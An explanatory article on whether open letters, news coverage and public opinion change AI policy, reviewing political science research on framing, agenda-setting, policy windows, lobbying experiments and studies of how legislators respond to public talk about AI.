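# Does public messaging change AI policy, and how do safety messages change in the mass media?

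## What would it mean for public messaging to change AI policy?

AI policy is the set of laws, executive orders, agency rules and international agreements that governments use to try to steer how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Public messaging is any attempt to influence AI policy through the general public, whether by open letters, newspaper commentary, advertisements, books, films, street protests or short videos. Campaigners who believe that AI could kill everyone use it, and so do the companies that make AI. Many of them think that in a democracy, people hear about a problem, they start to worry, and the government acts. That may be right, but it involves many separate events, and people who argue about AI often present evidence for one of them as if it proved the others.

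Political scientists distinguish between inside and outside strategies for influencing policy. *Outside Lobbying* (Tresch, 2021) defines the inside strategy as influencing policymakers through direct contact, such as a seat on an advisory board, a reply to a consultation or a private meeting. The outside strategy is to influence them indirectly, by mobilising public opinion. Outside tactics include press releases, petitions and strikes. Their ultimate goal, according to Tresch, is to put pressure on policymakers by winning media attention and changing public opinion. The studies in Tresch's review show that most groups combine the two strategies, although scholars long treated the outside strategy as a fallback for groups that nobody in government would meet.

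### From an open letter to a law

Suppose four hundred scientists publish an open letter in March asking the government to make AI companies test their most powerful systems for dangerous abilities before release. In October a legislator introduces a bill that would require such tests, and the scientists' friends credit the letter.

For the letter to lead to working rules in the way they imagine, several things have to happen in turn, and each needs its own evidence. Newspapers and broadcasters cover the letter. Members of the public notice, some come to favour testing, and enough come to care about it that they put pressure on officials. Officials then consider the matter, one of them produces a proposal, the legislature passes it, and an agency enforces it.

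Coverage is the easiest to check. Researchers can count articles and broadcasts and code what they contain, a method called content analysis. The count supports the scientists' case only if the articles are about the letter, since a product launch might also cause a rise in AI stories that week. Awareness is harder to check because many people don't read or watch the coverage. Surveys from before and after March would have to show that more people had heard of the idea of testing.

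Attitudes, meaning what people think should happen, come next. Researchers often study them with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different messages and then answer the same questions. If people who read the letter favour testing more than those who read something else, the letter changed minds, at least for the few minutes before the questions. The wording of a message or question can strongly affect the answers. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts forward, such as jobs, children or extinction. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) explains that highlighting some aspects of a situation promotes a view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one a gamble, against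 a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. 72 percent chose the certain result when the researchers described it as 200 people saved, but 22 percent chose it when they described it as 400 deaths. A poll that finds a majority for AI testing will likewise partly reflect how the pollster worded the question.

People can also favour a rule without it affecting how they vote. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. (Entman uses the word differently, for the prominence of a piece of information in a text.) To measure how much an issue matters, a pollster has to ask an open question about what the government should concentrate on, because someone who says yes to AI testing when a pollster proposes it may never mention AI unprompted. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people or officials pay attention to, as distinct from what they think about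 them. McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* quotes the political scientist Bernard Cohen's classic formulation, that the press often has little power over its readers' opinions but is "stunningly successful" at choosing which subjects they think about.

Pressure consists of actions such as calling a legislator's office, giving money, attending a town hall or changing one's vote. A survey respondent's statement that he would write to his representative is weak evidence of pressure, and the office's log of calls and letters is much better. To test whether pressure affects officials, researchers can run a field experiment in which they randomise a real action, such as which legislators receive an email, and record what the legislators then do. Hearings, speeches and questions to ministers are the usual signs of official attention, and their dates help show whether the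 pressure came first. If the legislator in the example had been holding hearings on AI testing since the previous year, the letter came too late to explain her interest.

The proposal has its own history. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé's 2026 report for the Brookings Institution, sets out the best-known account of this stage, which the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. Kingdon described three separate streams in politics. In the first, people come to recognise problems; in the second, experts develop solutions; the third consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law or decision can pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey research on Kingdon's model, stress that these windows are often very brief, which favours people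 who already have a draft. A dramatic event does not guarantee a window. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland in which the effect of a crisis depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use it. If the October bill copies a draft that a think tank circulated two years earlier, the letter may have created the opportunity for a bill whose content came from other people. Earlier drafts and interviews with staff would help to show whether this happened.

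Signé reviews later scholars who split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which vetoes, party numbers and bargaining determine whether the proposal becomes law. The October bill is evidence only about the agenda window. Evidence about the decision window would be the bill's passage, together with some sign that votes moved, such as a member who switched sides and explained why. Enforcement comes last, and Signé notes that obstacles at this stage often create a gap between the policy on paper and the result. In the example, evidence of enforcement would be an agency with staff, tests that companies have run, and a release that somebody delayed because of those tests.

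A public message can change policy without first changing public opinion. The legislator may have read about the letter and called the scientists that afternoon, before any voter had formed a view. If that call led to a change in policy, anyone judging the letter by polls from before and after it would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

### The missing comparison

Even good evidence for every link would leave some doubt about whether the messaging caused the bill, because the legislator might have introduced the same bill if the scientists had said nothing, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

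A single event can also cause both the coverage and the law. Say that in June criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital network. Reporters find the March letter and quote its signatories. The legislator, whose district includes the hospital, starts drafting a bill. The letter came first, then the coverage, then the bill, so to a researcher who looks only at dates, the sequence will seem to support the claim by the scientists' friends that the letter led to the bill.

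McCombs and Shaw faced a version of this problem in the study that launched research on agenda-setting. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues, then compared the answers with the contents of nine news outlets that served the town. The correlation between the outlets' emphasis and the voters' was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match, though it covered only a handful of broad issues such as foreign policy and law and order. McCombs and Shaw wrote that this did not prove the media had influenced voters, since voters and editors might have been responding to the same events. They thought that unlikely because few voters see a national campaign except through the news. Their argument is reasonable for a presidential campaign but weaker for AI, which many people now encounter directly at work, on their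 children's phones or as a data centre being built at the edge of town.

Officials also influence news coverage. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the coverage in Chapel Hill reflected the candidates' own emphasis to a considerable degree. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, cites earlier research in which AI coverage spiked around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. If the legislator announced in August that a bill was coming, the bill caused some of September's coverage.

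Campaigners make the comparison even harder because they choose which issues to campaign on. The political scientist Ken Kollman compared opinion data with interviews about interest groups' activities, and found that group leaders go public to take advantage of preferences people already hold. So when a campaign precedes a success, the campaigners may just have picked a popular cause.

Researchers can partly get around these problems. Randomising a message removes the common cause, but an experiment that measures only survey answers can't show whether the message changed a law. Time-series studies follow coverage, opinion and official attention week by week and can show which moved first, but they are less good at ruling out a third factor that moved all of them. Comparing many proposals at once avoids relying on a single famous success. *Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and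 Beyers, 2018) compared 78 European Union proposals, using media analysis and more than 200 interviews. It found that outside lobbying was in itself neither more nor less successful than inside lobbying. Outside lobbying worked when the lobbyist's position enjoyed popular endorsement in media debates and when the lobbyist joined a coalition. The study leaves open how much of that endorsement the lobbyists had created and how much already existed.

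### Who sends the messages

AI safety campaigners worry mainly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For years they relied on the inside strategy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, describes a movement that worked through long technical blog posts and closed-door meetings because its members feared that publicity would set off a race to build the AI they considered dangerous. That has changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who did as much as anyone to shape the case for existential risk, have turned to the public with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also spoke at a street protest in San Francisco in March 2026. Activist groups such as PauseAI used the outside strategy from the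 start.

Other critics focus on proximate harms, which people face now or expect soon, such as job loss, bias, harm to children or higher power bills. Some of them see talk of extinction as a distraction. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reports independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's argument that journalists who play up extinction draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and the energy and water that AI consumes. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, objects to optimistic hype, complaining that news organisations inflate each AI boom without looking up what they wrote during the last one.

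AI companies can work both strategies at once, because product launches make news and large firms can get meetings with policymakers. In a 2018 British study that Nielsen cites, industry products, initiatives or announcements prompted nearly 60 percent of articles on AI, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Those figures come from a quieter time for AI news, before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Signé also cites recent work by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" that can define the problem, present their own platforms as the solution and pay for the lobbying.

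Technology money also funds election campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other technology figures back Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Public First, which wants stricter rules, said it spent more than $63 million. Its backers include the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, so industry funding doesn't reliably indicate what one of these groups will argue.

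Journalists pass on other people's messages, but they are also senders themselves because they decide what runs and under which headline. McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper used only about 15 percent of the material available to it on a given day. Entman warns that reporters can follow the rules of objective reporting and still let the most skilful media manipulators impose the dominant frame.

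All of these senders gained a larger audience between 2023 and 2026. AI coverage was already growing before then, and *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) lists studies from as early as 2017 that found a sharp increase. But catastrophic risk was still discussed mostly by specialists, even after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a bestseller on it in 2014. Then ChatGPT introduced ordinary users to AI, and in 2023 open letters by prominent researchers and an article by Yudkowsky in TIME magazine brought the argument about catastrophe to general readers. By 2026 AI was an election issue, for reasons that went well beyond that argument. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that voters' opposition to data centres helped to shape key races, and NDTV Profit lists a series of AI-enabled hacks among the causes of public unease. In NBC's exit poll,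 two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Most of them were probably not thinking of existential risk, which ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer.

People disagree about whether attention on this scale moves policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that whichever organised constituencies take part will shape the result. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement because he thinks a clumsy mass campaign could ruin the safety community's best assets, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. People also disagree over message fidelity, which is how much of a message, including its qualifications, survives retelling. The four hundred scientists asked for tests before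 release. If voters hear a warning about killer robots, and then talk to legislators mainly about data centres, they may create real pressure for a law, but that law may contain nothing about testing.

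## Do news coverage and public opinion change policy in general?

Most of the good evidence on whether publicity changes policy comes from subjects other than AI, such as immigration, taxes and veterans' benefits. Researchers have studied nearly every step between a newspaper article and a law, but none of the studies below follows a single message through all of them.

### What a handful of articles can do

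Coverage and public interest tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other. To test whether coverage affects public interest, King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, spent nearly five years persuading news organisations to let a coin flip decide when they published. Thirty-three outlets, most of them small, took part in the main experiments.

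For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on one subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The subject couldn't be breaking news, because the articles had to stay relevant for a week or two. King and colleagues then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected nothing unusual to happen in that area. For immigration, for example, they avoided any week in which the president was due to give a speech about it. They flipped a coin to choose one of the two weeks. In that week the outlets published the articles, usually on a Tuesday, and promoted them as they normally would. In the other week the outlets carried on as usual. The team ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Americans' posts on Twitter.

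On the first day, posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4 percent, or roughly 4,400 posts. The effect shrank daily and was about zero by the sixth day, by which time the articles had produced 13,166 extra posts on average. The paper's headline figure, a 62.7 percent increase, compares nearly a week of extra posts with the volume of one ordinary day. Compared with the volume for the whole week, the increase was 10.4 percent. The estimate is imprecise because the researchers, to save money, stopped adding experiments once the result reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. According to their supplement, a rough confidence interval would therefore run from about zero to about twice the estimate.

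It is still remarkable that about three small magazines could increase national discussion of a topic by roughly a tenth. The number of people posting rose by 23.9 percent on the first day, so the extra posts didn't come only from the same people posting more. Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally, although the participating outlets included The Nation, Ms. Magazine and Truthout, which are all on the left. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' side, but King and colleagues don't claim that anybody changed their mind, since people who already agreed with the articles may just have spoken up.

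The experiment measured public discussion, and its data include no votes, bills or hearings. King and colleagues believe that collective public expression has a powerful effect on officials, but they cite other scholars for that claim. They note that a new episode of the television drama Scandal set off about a hundred times as much Twitter activity as the experiment did.

In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) later tested whether news changes what people think. They worked with Focus Online, a German news site that reaches about 45 percent of the country's adult internet users at least once a month. In four experiments with a total of about 15,000 participants, they randomly assigned people to see true or false news on crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. The news had a large effect on people's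 factual beliefs but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term.

These were single exposures, and years of coverage might do more. But if the German result holds elsewhere, a campaign that wins coverage will mostly draw on preferences people already have. That fits Kollman's finding that interest group leaders tend to go public on causes that are already popular.

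### Whose preferences become policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined how often and why the government adopts policies that most people already want. National surveys between 1981 and 2002 had asked people whether they were for or against 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy, and Gilens and Page checked whether the government adopted each one within four years.

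Earlier studies had found that US policy agreed with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. Gilens and Page suspected that this was misleading, because wealthy people and lobbies might be causing policies that the majority also happened to like. So they measured three sets of preferences for every proposal. For average citizens, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution. For economic elites, they used people at the ninetieth percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. For organised interests, they counted the powerful lobbies and industries on each side and gave half weight to those that were only somewhat in favour or opposed. They then calculated

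net alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

The logarithms make each additional group count for less than the one before. With no groups against, five strongly in favour give a score of about 1.8, and ten give about 2.4.

Each measure predicted policy when Gilens and Page used it alone. They then put all three into one regression, which in effect compares proposals that had similar support from the affluent and the lobbies but different support from average citizens. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two coefficients barely changed. With affluent people and lobbies held neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30 percent chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18 to 45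 percent.

Critics reply that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing. Gilens and Page's own data support this, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two groups' preferences across the 1,779 proposals. When both groups want a policy, we can't tell from its adoption which of them caused it, so the estimate of each group's influence depends heavily on the proposals where they differed. The distinction may not matter much to a campaigner whose cause appeals to both groups. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary citizens often get the policies they want, but argue that this happens because people with more influence agree with them. They add that the disagreements concern important matters such as taxes, trade and corporate regulation.

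Even if this reply is right, majority support is often not enough to change policy. About 30 percent of proposals with narrow majority support became policy, compared with about 43 percent of those with 80 percent support. These are simple counts that don't depend on the regression. Gilens and Page attribute the rates to the many points at which the American system lets somebody block a change, such as the division of Congress into two chambers. Lobbies use those points, and on 55 percent of the proposals where at least one of the listed groups took a side, most of the groups were opposed.

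The study is less useful for judging whether campaigns work. Gilens and Page recorded what people told pollsters they wanted, but not how much they cared or whether they did anything about it. All three measures together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government did, so events, timing and skilful advocates could account for much of the rest. Another result is more encouraging for a small campaign group. Business groups had more influence in total than groups with mass membership, such as unions, but mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each fight. An individual group of either kind had about the same influence.

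### Whom politicians follow

Before politicians can act on an issue, they have to pay attention to it. Monthly polls are too infrequent to show whether voters or politicians raised an issue first, so *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) used daily data from Twitter. It analyzed 651,116 tweets by members of the US Congress in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from the 36 largest American news outlets and from samples of the public. The public samples were random American users, people who followed at least one major news outlet, and supporters of each party, defined as people who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none from the other party.

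The researchers used a computer model to sort the tweets into topics, and kept the 46 that were political issues. They then tested whether one group's attention to an issue over the previous seven days helped to predict another group's attention, after allowing for the second group's own recent behaviour. They found that Congress followed the public more than it led it. For example, when Republican supporters raised their attention to an issue by 10 percentage points for a day, members of Congress from both parties increased theirs by about 3 points in total over the next 15 days. The same increase by members of Congress predicted a rise of only 0.75 to 1.25 points among Republican supporters.

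Members of Congress responded most to their own party's supporters, then to people who follow the news, and least to the random sample of users. A 10-point jump in how much the random sample talked about an issue predicted a rise of about 2 points among Democrats in Congress and 1.5 among Republicans. But ordinary users talked about politics so little that jumps of that size are unlikely, which makes the gap larger in practice. Such jumps are more plausible among party supporters. Each party in Congress responded most strongly on the issues its supporters cared about, such as gun violence for Democrats and a scandal at the tax authority for Republicans.

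News outlets' attention predicted every other group's attention better than the reverse. When the outlets followed another group, they mainly followed party supporters. A campaign that wins over committed party supporters may therefore reach Congress both directly and through the news.

Barberá and colleagues call their findings descriptive, since an outside event may have reached one group a day before another. Their main list of topics also came from the tweets of members of Congress, so it could not include an issue that no member had mentioned yet. The results were similar when they built the topics from everyone's tweets, but even these results describe attention in general rather than how an unfamiliar problem first gets noticed.

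Two of the same researchers, Andreu Casas and Jonathan Nagler, later worked on a study of state legislatures, which write much of America's technology law. That study, *Bottom Up?* (2026), uses more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021. State legislators consistently took up issues that members of Congress were discussing. They also responded strongly to the public in their own states and moderately to regional media. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study, adds that partisans who follow state politics closely had particular influence. Neither presidents nor national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had a substantial effect.

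If that is right, an opinion piece in a national newspaper is a poor way to reach a state senator directly. It might still reach her indirectly if a member of Congress or engaged people in her state start talking about the subject. But both Twitter studies measured what legislators talked about, and a legislator can post about a problem without introducing a bill.

### Does it matter who brings the message?

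The studies so far concern large groups of people. Researchers have also run randomised experiments on lobbying by individuals who visit legislators' offices. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such field experiments, run in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

The most informative study took place in the lower house of a southern state and involved 16 bills to help veterans. A citizen advocate briefed some of the legislators. He was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who interviewed legislators on a public-access television show. A nonpartisan member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information. Each man briefed the great majority of the legislators on his list in person. The researchers then checked whether the legislators cosponsored the bills.

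The advocate had no detectable effect, but the staff member raised support by about 4 percentage points. His raw effect was more than 10 points, but the mix of bills differed by chance between the groups, and the smaller estimate corrects for that. Camp and colleagues think legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outsiders, however well connected and sincere the outsiders are. This interpretation is sensible, but the experiment had only one advocate and one staff member, so it can't separate the effect of the job from the effect of the person.

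In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists for colleges and universities sent written information to about 200 legislators in a northeastern state and asked them to tweet their support for education funding. The information made no measurable difference. In the last experiment, the emails came from the president of a trade association, and no legislator tweeted, whether or not they had received one. That may show only that legislators seldom tweet about student aid on request.

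These results seem to conflict with Gilens and Page's finding that organised interests have a lot of influence. But Camp and colleagues tested only whether expert information from a lobbyist changes a legislator's public position on an already drafted bill. Lobbies also give money, write drafts and stop bills from coming to a vote. Relationships may matter too. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for a policy by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner.

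The experiments also did not test public pressure. The veteran brought facts about bills but no voters from the legislator's district. The closest evidence on public pressure in Camp and colleagues' review is a 2020 experiment by Yan with phone calls to state legislators. Calls from an interest group's staff did not affect support for the group's legislation, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

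### When publicity matters more

In a 2006 review, the political scientists Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst argued that the media's power over politicians' agendas depends on circumstances such as the type of issue. They also distinguished symbolic responses by politicians, such as speeches, from substantive ones, such as laws and budgets. The Twitter studies above cover only symbolic responses.

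The effect of news coverage probably depends partly on competition from other news. King and colleagues deliberately chose quiet weeks for their experiments, and warn that articles may have a different effect when a large story is breaking. They also looked informally at a New York Times story on fracking and drinking water, which appeared when little else was happening in that policy area. Discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent for a day, compared with 19 percent in their experiments. But the Times has far more readers than the outlets in the experiments, and the story was a surprise, so it is hard to tell whether the larger rise came from the lack of other news, the readership or the surprise.

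Canes-Wrone and Shotts, cited by Barberá and colleagues, found that public opinion influences presidents particularly on issues that directly affect people's daily lives. Elections may also make politicians a little more responsive, since members of Congress responded slightly more to the general public in 2014, when they faced voters, than in 2013.

The condition that has received the most attention is how visible an issue is to the public. Gilens and Page trace the idea to the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who suggested that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens in conflicts that involve few people and get little notice. Pepper Culpepper, who studied the rules on corporate takeovers, calls this "quiet politics". When voters ignore an issue, a politician gains little by learning about it or by defying the companies that understand it best, so the companies usually get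 the rules they want. Once many voters start to care, the politician has a reason to oppose the companies, and their expertise gives them less influence.

On this account, publicity can help a campaign without persuading anyone, because it changes who pays attention to the issue. Gilens and Page's data are a poor test of this, because pollsters seldom ask about obscure rules, so nearly all of the 1,779 proposals were already fairly visible. Average citizens still had no measurable independent influence on them. Either visibility matters less than Culpepper thinks, or an issue needs much more of it than the subject of a typical poll question gets. De Bruycker and Beyers's European study gives his account some support, because it found that outside lobbying succeeded when the lobbyist's position had popular backing in the media.

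### What to expect for a technical issue that has just become prominent

AI is such an issue, and the studies suggest that it should be fairly easy to get people talking about it. The talk will probably fade within a week unless something renews it. A campaign that can place one good article would do better to plan a series and publish when there is little other news on the subject.

Legislators are more likely to notice when the people talking are committed supporters of their own party. This creates a difficulty for AI safety, which neither party has adopted. If one party's supporters take it up, that party's politicians will probably pay more attention, but politicians on the other side may then see it as their opponents' cause, and they may have the votes to block it. Politicians will probably also respond more readily to everyday worries, such as the power bills behind many data-centre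 protests, than to a risk that nobody has experienced.

Public pressure is likely to be weakest on technical details. Voters can make a legislator want to do something about AI, but they are unlikely to call her office about how a bill defines a dangerous capability or which companies it exempts. Even when an issue gets heavy news coverage, these clauses can stay as obscure as the takeover rules that Culpepper studied. Companies keep their advantage there, and the veterans experiment suggests that a legislator will take a briefing on such a clause more seriously from nonpartisan staff than from an advocate. Safety groups that want particular wording in a law would then need someone inside the legislature, even if their publicity succeeds.

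Finally, it should be easier to stop a new AI policy than to pass one. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes that 80 percent of the public supported failed more often than they succeeded, so polls showing overwhelming support for testing AI systems are weak grounds for expecting Congress to require it. But AI companies face the same obstacles when they need a new law, for instance to override existing state rules.

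## Do lawmakers respond to what the public and advocates say about AI?

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, has worked on two studies that test this directly. One measured how state legislators reacted to emails about AI, and it gives good evidence that a well-chosen message gets a legislator's attention. The other compared what the public and Congress posted about AI. Its evidence that Congress follows the public on AI is weaker than it first appears, though the study is often taken to show this.

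### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the United States. Each email offered information about AI and invited the legislator to a webinar that December. They randomly varied the rest of the message.

Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email had two versions, one framing AI as a matter of technological competition and the other as a matter of ethics. The competition story described the growing rivalry between the US and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

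Schiff and Schiff measured whether anyone in the office clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. Among legislators of both parties, stories and expert information worked about equally well, as did the ethical and competition frames. This surprised the researchers because people in AI policy emphasize technical expertise and much of the official discussion treats AI as a tool of innovation.

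These percentages are relative increases, so they don't mean that a third of legislators responded. If 3 in 100 control offices had engaged, a 34 percent increase would bring that to about 4 in 100.

Clicks are also weak evidence of an effect on policy. The staff member who handles the inbox may be the one clicking, and an opponent of regulation may click out of curiosity as readily as a supporter. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but it shows only that someone was willing to learn. The study didn't measure votes, bills or changes of opinion. The veterans experiment described earlier did measure support for bills, and it found no detectable effect of briefings from an outside advocate. The control email also gave readers less reason to click, since a think tank's home page is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest.

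Based on this result, a safety group that writes to legislators can lead with a real case instead of a technical summary and do just as well, and it doesn't have to present its concerns as a race with China to get a hearing. But the experiment tested only direct contact with lawmakers. The emails came from a think tank and involved no voters, so the experiment doesn't show whether publicity affects lawmakers.

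### Does Congress follow the public on AI?

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied this question using data from January 2017 to December 2019. He collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. Members of Congress rarely mentioned AI in their roughly 1.1 million posts from those three years, and fewer than half of the members mentioned it at all.

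He then used lists of keywords to sort the posts and articles into three frames. Words such as "growth", "invest" and "productivity" marked the innovation frame. "China", "arms race" and "military" marked the competition frame. The ethics frame combined keywords for privacy, bias, unemployment, safety, threats and human control. A post about racist software and a post about human extinction would both count as ethics, so the study can't separate existential risk from proximate harms.

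Schiff first compared the groups' posts within the same week. When public posts about AI rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical fluctuation, Congress published about 1.5 more posts than usual that week. He reports this as a 22.4 percent increase over a weekly average of 6.66 posts. (His total of 1,477 posts over three years averages more than nine a week, which would make the increase about 16 percent.) He reports increases of 20.2 percent for posts about innovation, 13.1 percent for ethics and 3.7 percent for competition, but the last two were not statistically significant.

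In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's posts went with only 2.4 percent more posts from the public. This is far below 22 percent mainly because Congress posted so rarely. One or two extra posts are a big change for a group that averages fewer than ten a week, while public posts averaged 31,000 a week and varied much less in proportion. The gap therefore doesn't show that the public leads and Congress follows. The two results were almost equally significant, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.002, as we would expect if both groups' posts rose and fell in the same weeks, because each would then predict the other about equally well.

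To see who moved first, Schiff used vector autoregression, a method that forecasts several series at once from their own past and from each other's. The question, as in Barberá and colleagues' study, is whether last week's public talk helps to predict this week's talk in Congress. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress looks like this:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

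C, P and N are the week-to-week changes in posts by Congress, posts by the public and articles in the New York Times, and t is the current week. If p₁ and p₂ are both zero, the public's earlier posts add nothing to the forecast. The public and the Times each have an equation of the same form, so the model allows each of the three to influence the others.

The individual coefficients are hard to interpret because each series can affect the others, so researchers simulate a sudden jump in one series and trace what happens to the rest. In Schiff's simulations, a jump in public attention to AI raised attention in Congress, but there was no measurable effect in the other direction. Public posts accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's posts about AI. When posts were separated by frame, there was an effect for innovation but none for ethics or competition, as in the same-week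 comparison.

An appendix to the paper considerably weakens this evidence that the public leads. When Schiff used only public posts from one, two or three weeks earlier to predict Congress's posts, the effects were not statistically significant. His tests favoured models in which the two groups' posts changed in the same week. The simulations may partly reflect this same-week link, because they use a standard technique that attributes simultaneous changes to one series or another according to the order in which the researcher lists them.

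The study shows that the public and Congress talked about AI at the same time, but it gives only weak evidence about who started. Schiff warns against a causal reading because events outside the model could have influenced both groups. He thinks few such events would reach either group except through the news or each other. That seems optimistic, since a product launch or a White House announcement can prompt both groups to post about AI on the same afternoon. Daily data might have shown which group started, but Congress posted too rarely for that to be practical.

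### Why ethical concerns followed a different path

The ethics frame rose from almost none of Congress's posts about AI to about half of them in three years, while its share of public posts rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Congress evidently became interested in the ethics of AI for some reason other than a surge of public concern about it on Twitter. Schiff had expected the public to have special influence on ethical questions, because governments and companies were calling for more public involvement in AI policy and the public has a direct stake in harms such as biased software.

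Experts and organised advocates are the most likely explanation for the rise of ethics in Congress's discussion of AI. According to *Looking through a policy window*, a study of federal AI policy, people who campaigned on AI ethics were remarkably successful in getting social and ethical issues into the policy discussion. Their success was partial, since the government added these concerns to a strategy that was still mainly about economic and geopolitical advantage. Schiff's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, likewise concluded that the American AI agenda remained "primarily expert-driven". If that is right, the rise of ethics in Congress was a success for the inside strategy, although neither work rules out that other events contributed.

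The null result on ethics doesn't prove that lawmakers ignore the public's worries. The estimated effects, 13 percent for ethics and 20 percent for innovation, are too imprecise to show that one is larger than the other. The gap was wider when Schiff checked the results using individual members of Congress, with about 0.45 extra posts a week across Congress for innovation and 0.10 for ethics. But his keywords caught only about 70 percent of the public posts about ethics, compared with 95 percent for innovation, which would make a link on ethics harder to detect.

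The "public" in the study was also unusual, because it consisted of people who used the hashtag #AI in 2017, 2018 or 2019. They posted about innovation nearly four times as often as about ethics, and many of them probably worked in technology or had something to sell. Schiff defends the choice by arguing that people with a personal stake in an issue are the most likely to contact politicians about it. That is reasonable, but when Congress and this "public" discussed AI and economic growth in the same week, Congress's attention may have matched the industry's rather than that of voters.

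The results for the news media are more modest. In weeks when the New York Times ran more articles on AI than usual, Congress posted 13.1 percent more about AI overall and 18 percent more about innovation. More posts from Congress were in turn associated with 8.5 percent more articles. In the vector autoregression, the Times had a smaller effect on Congress than the public did, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Schiff treats the newspaper partly as a stand-in for public opinion, but its coverage of AI had no significant link with the public's posts in either direction, so the Times doesn't seem to have prompted people to use the hashtag.

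### What else predicts AI bills and votes

Posts are a symbolic response, and studying them can't explain why some states pass AI laws and others don't. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines whether party politics and the economy explain the difference. It covers 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, 27 of which became law.

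The study's main model follows each state year by year until it adopts its first AI law, and estimates which conditions make adoption more likely. States were less likely to introduce AI bills or adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. There was weaker evidence that states with larger economies, and states under full Democratic control, adopted more AI laws. Whether neighbouring states had already acted made no significant difference.

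Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers avoid legislating on AI when voters are anxious about the economy, because the public may think AI destroys jobs. If so, public feeling discourages AI legislation without anyone campaigning. But the data cover only a few years, and the inflation figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year. Unemployment also peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, which would have reduced the number of AI laws passed whatever legislators thought voters wanted.

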